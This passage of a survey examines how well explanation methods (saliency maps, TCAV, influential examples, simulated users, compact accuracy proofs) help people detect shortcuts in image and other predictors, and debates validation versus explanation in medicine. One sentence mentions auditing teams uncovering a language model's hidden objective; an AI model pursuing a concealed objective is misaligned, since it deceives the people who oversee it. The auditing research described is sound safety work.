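The researchers compared maps from faulty and normal networks, using the same scale of visual similarity. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag:

| Maps compared | Meaning of a high score | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
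|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | The method shows a known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal networks on an untagged image | The method gives no warning | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and normal networks on a tagged image | False alarms are likely | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | False alarms are likely | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

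All four methods highlighted the tag when the faulty network used it. They also highlighted it to a considerable extent when the normal network did not use it, perhaps because the letters have sharp edges. A person who saw the tag highlighted on a map could therefore easily conclude that a sound network relied on it. Guided Backpropagation has the highest score in all four rows, so its high score in the first row is weak evidence that it is the best method. The scores measure similarity between images, not the share of people who would wrongly conclude that a network relies on the tag.

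The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods give no sign of a shortcut when the image does not contain the signal. But a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak on their own scale, so the maps from the two networks did differ. Separate training runs alone could explain the difference, and comparing two normal networks would show whether they do. In either case, an auditor usually has only one network and no normal map for comparison.

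*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut, using a measure that applies to any type of explainer. It is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some of these explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts.

How much the second row matters in practice depends on how common the signal is. If 2% of the images have a tag, a random sample of ten includes a tagged image only 18% of the time, and an auditor would need 114 images for a 90% chance of seeing one. But here the researchers had tagged a whole class in the training data, so an auditor with access to those data would soon have found a tagged image.

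On hand X-rays with a blurred background, the scores in the first row fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. The maps did not show the blur shortcut even when the image contained it and the researchers knew where it was.

#### Concepts and influential training images

The same study tested two other kinds of explanation. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a network's prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that contain the concept, and TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on these images from its activations on other images. The classifier gives a direction, and TCAV measures how the score for a class changes as the activations move along it.

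When the user chose the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the faulty network relied on them. It did not detect the blur, but it raised fewer false alarms than the maps did. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as joints of the hand, the results for the faulty and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV can therefore reveal a shortcut only if the user already suspects it.

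A variant called ACE is meant to find the concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and that it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged image, a faulty network's ranking contained more tagged training images, which could alert someone who noticed them. But faulty networks also scored higher on a common measure of ranking quality, the share of top images that belong to the correct class, so the fault would have made someone who relied on this measure more confident in the network.

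#### The study with 200 people

Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the other. Some participants saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

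| Participants saw | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A median of 3 is neutral, so only the group with both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been told about the signals.

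Explanations seem to have worked slightly better in the control group, which had no warning. People in this group who saw only predictions gave the faulty classifier a 4, while those who saw any kind of explanation gave it a 3. The researchers report these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal classifier kept its 4, so these explanations apparently made people a little more doubtful of the faulty one in particular. Influential training images lowered both ratings, so they made people more cautious without helping them distinguish the two classifiers. Many companies would still use the faulty classifier if its rating fell from 4 to 3.

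A warning without explanations was no use at all. It lowered the rating of the normal classifier and left the faulty one at 4.

Mistakes can be hard to find even in readable predictors. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people had trouble finding the mistakes of a linear model of house prices, even though they could see its coefficients. However, most of the teams that audited a language model for a hidden objective found the objective without a hint, though they had far more to work with than a few maps.

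### Simulated users

Studies with hundreds of people are expensive, so most of them compare only a few explanation methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose screening the methods first with a simulated user. Where the program that compared forests followed a fixed rule, their simulated user is a machine-learning model that learns how to use the explanations. The procedure has three steps:

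1. Define a question with a known answer, and collect many examples of the information that a participant would see, each with the correct answer.
2. Train a model, called the agent, to give the answer from that information.
3. Measure the agent's accuracy on new examples, and repeat the procedure for each explanation method.

One of their questions is whether a predictor's training data contained a bug, such as missing values filled in with the feature's average or two features that carry the same information. Since a single predictor gives only one answer, the researchers train many, some on clean data and some on corrupted data. The agent reads explanations from each predictor and decides whether it was trained on corrupted data.

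If a well-trained agent cannot answer the question from the explanations, the explanations probably lack the necessary information, and people are unlikely to do better. Success is weaker evidence, because the agent may use patterns that no person would notice. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using these simulations to plan user studies, not to replace them. They report that when agents' accuracy differed significantly between two explanation methods, people's results differed in the same way.

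However, the method cannot simulate a search for an unknown fault, because the agent learns from labelled examples of the bug before the test. Its accuracy shows whether the fault leaves a trace in the explanations. That trace is necessary for finding the fault, but an unprepared person might not recognise it.

### Comparing the studies

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, argue that the best test of an explanation gives everyone the same task and withholds the explanation from a randomly chosen group. If the two groups do equally well, the explanation was of no use for that task. Few of the experiments in this table meet that standard:

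| Study and task | Who judged | What they knew of the fault | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues: choose a newsgroup classifier | Lay people, 100 per setting | Not told | Another explainer, but no group without explanations | People were good at choosing the better classifier, and best with LIME and submodular pick |
| Ribeiro and colleagues: remove bad words | Lay people, starting with 10 | Not told | Random choice of documents | Accuracy on new pages rose |
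| Ribeiro and colleagues: choose between matched forests | A program | Recognised every artificial feature | Other explainers | LIME with submodular pick did best |
| Ribeiro and colleagues: husky or wolf | 27 graduate students | Not told, but 12 mentioned the background at once | The same people before explanations | Trust fell from 10 people to 3 |
| González and colleagues: choose a question-answering model | 48 online workers | No planted shortcut in the harder pair | No group without explanations | 85% or 52% correct for the harder pair, depending on the method |
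| Adebayo and colleagues (2020): rate a classifier | 54 people | Asked for a general rating | A normal classifier, but no group without explanations | Median of 2, 2 or 3 for the faulty classifier |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2022): rate a classifier | People in a study of 200, with a warning | Told of possible signals | Predictions only | Only TCAV led to rejection |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2022): rate a classifier | People in the same study, without a warning | Not told | Predictions only | Median of 3 with explanations and 4 without |
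| Chen and colleagues: detect a data bug | A trained agent | Learned from labelled examples | Other explainers | Large differences between methods matched those for people |

The most favourable results come from studies that lacked a separate control group that saw no explanations. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had one and found only small benefits for people who had not been warned. But the tasks also differed, so the earlier results might have held with a control group. "Posting" and snow are easier to recognise as irrelevant than a blurred background, and choosing between two predictors is easier than rating one alone.

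Davis and colleagues also object to measuring trust, as the husky study did, because an explanation can raise or lower trust without helping anyone make a better decision. To test whether explanations help people find faults, they suggest that researchers first agree on why a predictor made each mistake in a set. People with and without explanations would then try to name the reasons, and the researchers would count how often each group was right.

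## From a true explanation to a judgement of the predictor

Suppose a predictor diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the patient's position in the picture. It may still be right about nearly every patient, because hospital staff more often X-ray very ill people in bed. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The predictor matches the outcomes (its diagnoses are usually right).
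- The explanation matches the predictor (the diagnoses do depend on position).
- The predictor works as the world works (position is part of the disease).

In this example the diagnoses are right and the explanation is true, but position is no part of how pneumonia arises.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use "reliability" for a match with the outcomes and "faithfulness" for a match with the predictor. They argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness together cannot establish that the predictor shares the structure of the thing it predicts. They criticize the common scientific practice of training a network on, say, brain scans, explaining it with a method like SHAP, and treating the explanation as a finding about the brain.

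### Perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness

Some shortcuts are easy to catch because they fail elsewhere, as happened when the COVID-19 networks were tested on X-rays from new hospitals. Oh and Jin imagine a shortcut that holds at every hospital anyone can test. One network uses signs of disease and another uses the patient's position, but the two cues always coincide, so the networks make the same predictions and have identical validation records. Testing at more hospitals doesn't help tell the networks apart unless the cues differ at one of those hospitals.

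One sick patient in a healthy patient's position would be enough to tell the two networks apart. Without such a patient, someone has to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, and choosing the right edit or ward takes medical knowledge. A faithful explanation can also tell the networks apart, because it shows that one uses position and the other uses the lungs. But it describes both features in the same way, so a person has to know that position is the wrong one.

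In their last case, the predictor uses no shortcut and is right on every possible input. A shop worker stacks cans in a triangle, with one can in the top row, two in the next, and so on. One program finds the total for n rows by adding up the rows, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both are always right, and each has a faithful explanation, but only the first works the way the worker does. A scientist who had only one of the programs would have the same evidence of reliability and faithfulness whichever one it was. If she concluded that the worker built the stack the way her program computes the total, she could be right only by luck.

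This seems correct about the inner mechanism. The argument is weaker for the answers to what-if questions, which Oh and Jin also count as part of the structure. Both programs give the right total for any number of rows, so both correctly predict what another row would add. A predictor that is right on "every input" also answers what-if questions about its inputs correctly, whatever its mechanism, provided that those inputs include deliberate changes. A predictor that reads a barometer may be right about every storm so far and still be wrong once somebody turns the needle by hand.

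Oh and Jin also consider the objection that researchers could allow only models built to follow the known causes, so that a faithful explanation would describe real structure. They reply that the researchers put that structure there themselves, and that the model may still carry out each step differently from the world. So researchers need outside knowledge either way. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because scientists nearly always have some, and Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses to test.

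Judging a predictor often doesn't require shared structure. Oh and Jin agree that reliability is enough to justify believing a prediction. A hospital wants to know whether the predictor will be right about its own patients, including next year's. An explanation is useful to the hospital if it helps forecast when the predictor will fail.

### When interpretation counts as evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretation can itself evaluate a model if its claims meet three standards. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and the interpretation holds beyond the training data. It must also be predictive, meaning that it states what the model will do under untested conditions.

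Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model writes "El doctor", the masculine form. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine word, and that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron could then stand for "doctor", which would mean that the model picks the gender from the profession. It could also stand for "male", in which case its role would be innocent. Nothing in the training data can decide between them, but other sentences can:

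| Person in the sentence | If the neuron means "doctor" | If it means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Fires | Fires |
| Female doctor | Fires | Silent |
| Male nurse | Silent | Fires |
| Female nurse | Silent | Silent |

The two middle rows make the interpretation falsifiable, but a result supporting "male" would not show that the model is free of gender bias. The original sentence does not give the doctor's gender, so if a "male" neuron fires on it, some earlier part of the model has treated the doctor as a man. The researcher would need to compare the sentence with one about a nurse, and could do that using only the translations.

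Lee and colleagues admit that current methods fall short, and they rate four families of these methods. Concept bottleneck models predict concepts that people have named, then compute the answer from those concepts. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's activations.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
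| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Sparse autoencoders are rated poorly partly because of a study of a feature linked to a chat model's refusals. The feature came from chat conversations and did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

### Turning an explanation into a test

A claim about what a predictor relies on can often be turned into a number. Suppose someone says that a predictor relies wholly on a marker, such as a tag in the corner of an image. The marker appears in 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, and the classes are equally common. If a is the marker's frequency among positives and b its frequency among negatives, then

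accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − b)

which is 90% here. But a predictor that used real signs of disease might also score 90%, so this score is no evidence for the explanation. The two accounts differ on other data:

| Marker among positives | Marker among negatives | Accuracy if the predictor uses only the marker | Accuracy if it uses real signs that are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
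| 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

A hundred new cases with the marker equally common in both classes would be enough to test the explanation. Allowing for sampling error, the predictor would usually score between 40% and 60% if the explanation is true, and above 80% if the predictor uses real signs. A score of 70% would refute the claim that the predictor relies wholly on the marker, but would fit a predictor that follows the marker for half the patients and real signs for the others.

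A score near 50% could have another cause, such as a new scanner whose images the predictor can't handle, so it helps to check individual predictions too. If the explanation is true, the predictor should call every marked case positive and every unmarked case negative. The original data can usually be used to test this. Among 1,000 held-out cases, about 50 should be positives without the marker and about 50 negatives with it, and the predictor should get exactly those 100 wrong. New or edited cases are needed only when the marker and the disease always occur together, as position and disease did in the example from Oh and Jin.

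In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting, so it accepts "(())" and rejects ")(". Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings where the rules agree. On 1,000 new strings where the rules disagree, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

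The researchers examined each network's attention on the familiar strings only and tried to predict which rule the network would follow on the new ones. In some networks, an attention head distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which is where nesting fails. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Attention patterns were therefore more predictive here than in the table from Lee and colleagues, who rate them as not predictive.

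But when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some types had been working against the nesting rule. The attention pattern indicated which rule the network had learned but was not the mechanism that carried it out. An explanation can therefore predict well and still be wrong about causes. Good predictions may be enough for an evaluator, but the link between heads and rules came from comparing hundreds of networks, and someone with a single predictor would have to train many similar ones to establish it. Some of the simplest networks also judged the new strings by their first bracket, a rule they did not use on familiar strings. Someone studying familiar inputs could easily miss such a rule.

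### Proving a network's accuracy from its mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

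The researchers found that each network has an attention head that copies the numbers it attends to, and that this head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. With the input 5, 9, 2, 7, the 9 would get about 92% of the attention.

Each proof has two parts. A mathematical argument shows that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. A record of running the program on one network's weights then gives a lower bound for that network. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because it only makes the bound lower. The length of a proof is roughly the number of calculations the program performs:

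| Proof | Calculations | Average lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use all of the explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof relies on the fact that one of these networks is right about 5, 9, 2, 7 if it is right about simpler inputs with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value, such as 5, 9, 5, 7. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than running every input, and the bound falls by less than five points.

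The shortest proof is only another 16 times shorter, but its bound is 25 points weaker. It saves work by assuming the worst case for each part of the network that the explanation leaves out, and these worst cases may be unable to occur together. For example, one part might do the most harm when the last number is 3 and another when it is 60, but the last number can't be both. Without the researchers' method for reducing this particular loss, the bound was 35%.

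Larger networks make the problem worse. If ten parts each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1, the errors will usually partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for a total error of up to 1. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of errors the main obstacle to their approach.

Testing one of these networks on 10,000 random inputs would give its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence, so nobody needs a proof for that. The proofs are more useful for testing explanations. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly describes the method as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism by its accuracy and simplicity.

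Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs of accuracy to settle a disagreement between two earlier studies, which had given different explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Neither explanation led to a useful bound on accuracy. A proof based on a new explanation, which incorporated parts of both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, and the check ran three times faster than trying every input. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete or the proven bound may be too low.

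These proofs took a lot of manual work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the errors were too large to give a useful bound on the whole model, but the bounds for single MLP layers were informative. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify how far a replacement network can differ from a language model at one layer. This guarantee applies to the explanation, not to the model's performance.

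The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original proofs, now looks for good estimates instead of guarantees. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, an explanation of a network is an estimate of its accuracy calculated from its weights. For a network with 10 parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Measuring that rate would have taken tens of thousands of test inputs. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They know what several neurons do in a network with 432 parameters, but they have not been able to turn this into an adequate estimate of its accuracy.

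Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) had more success on networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. With the same amount of computation, their estimates beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and the advantage grew for rarer events. Ordinary testing is weakest on rare failures, so the method could matter a great deal if it worked on trained networks, but extending it to them is still an open problem.

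### The case for validation in medicine

No medical predictor has anything close to such a proof, and some writers think that doctors should not ask for explanations. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories of disease have also led doctors to use treatments that didn't work. London concludes that carefully gathered evidence of a predictor's accuracy for a particular use matters more than an account of how it works.

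In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add that current explanations are unreliable for explaining individual decisions. A heat map may highlight the right part of an X-ray without showing which feature there affected the network's output, and doctors tend to assume that the feature was a sensible one. Ghassemi et al. recommend thorough validation instead, although they accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

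The user studies described earlier mostly support them about single decisions. The marker example supports them on another point, because the new data showed what the predictor relied on. But validators can choose such data only if they already suspect the marker, and an explanation that identifies the marker gives them a hypothesis to test.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A predictor's accuracy may depend on which scanner a hospital buys, unlike aspirin's effect. Good evidence for a drug comes from trials that measure what happens to patients who take it. The equivalent for a predictor would be a trial in which some doctors use it and others don't, a much more demanding test than scoring it on held-out data.

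Bastani and colleagues examined a diabetes predictor that gave low scores to patients who had recently seen a doctor. If those scores were accurate, they would pass a check against outcomes. A trial might eventually have revealed the harm of taking preventive care away from those patients, but the tree that imitated the predictor made the problem visible without one.

### Useful features that people do not recognise

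People can also reject a feature that works. Pinto and Paquette treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, but the explanation may seem implausible only because of a gap in what people know. If London is right that medical knowledge is patchy, doctors will sometimes be wrong about which features make sense. A tag on an X-ray is easy to judge, but it would be harder to judge a skin cancer predictor that relied on the texture of healthy skin near the lesion, since the texture might reflect sun damage or only the type of camera.

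Developers can test this by training a second predictor without the feature and comparing the two on data from other places. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the words people distrusted, accuracy on new web pages rose, so on the whole the people were right. But suppose removing skin texture lowers accuracy from 88% to 82% at each of five outside hospitals that use different cameras. The feature is then useful at those hospitals, however odd it looks, because removing it would cause six more wrong diagnoses per hundred patients.

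This does not show that skin texture plays any part in the disease, because a shortcut that held at all five hospitals would give the same result. Relying on such a shortcut may be acceptable for prediction, as Oh and Jin allow, but the result is not a reason to treat a patient's skin texture. A hospital that keeps the feature should continue to check how often it occurs in patients with and without cancer, since a change in those rates could make the predictor less accurate.
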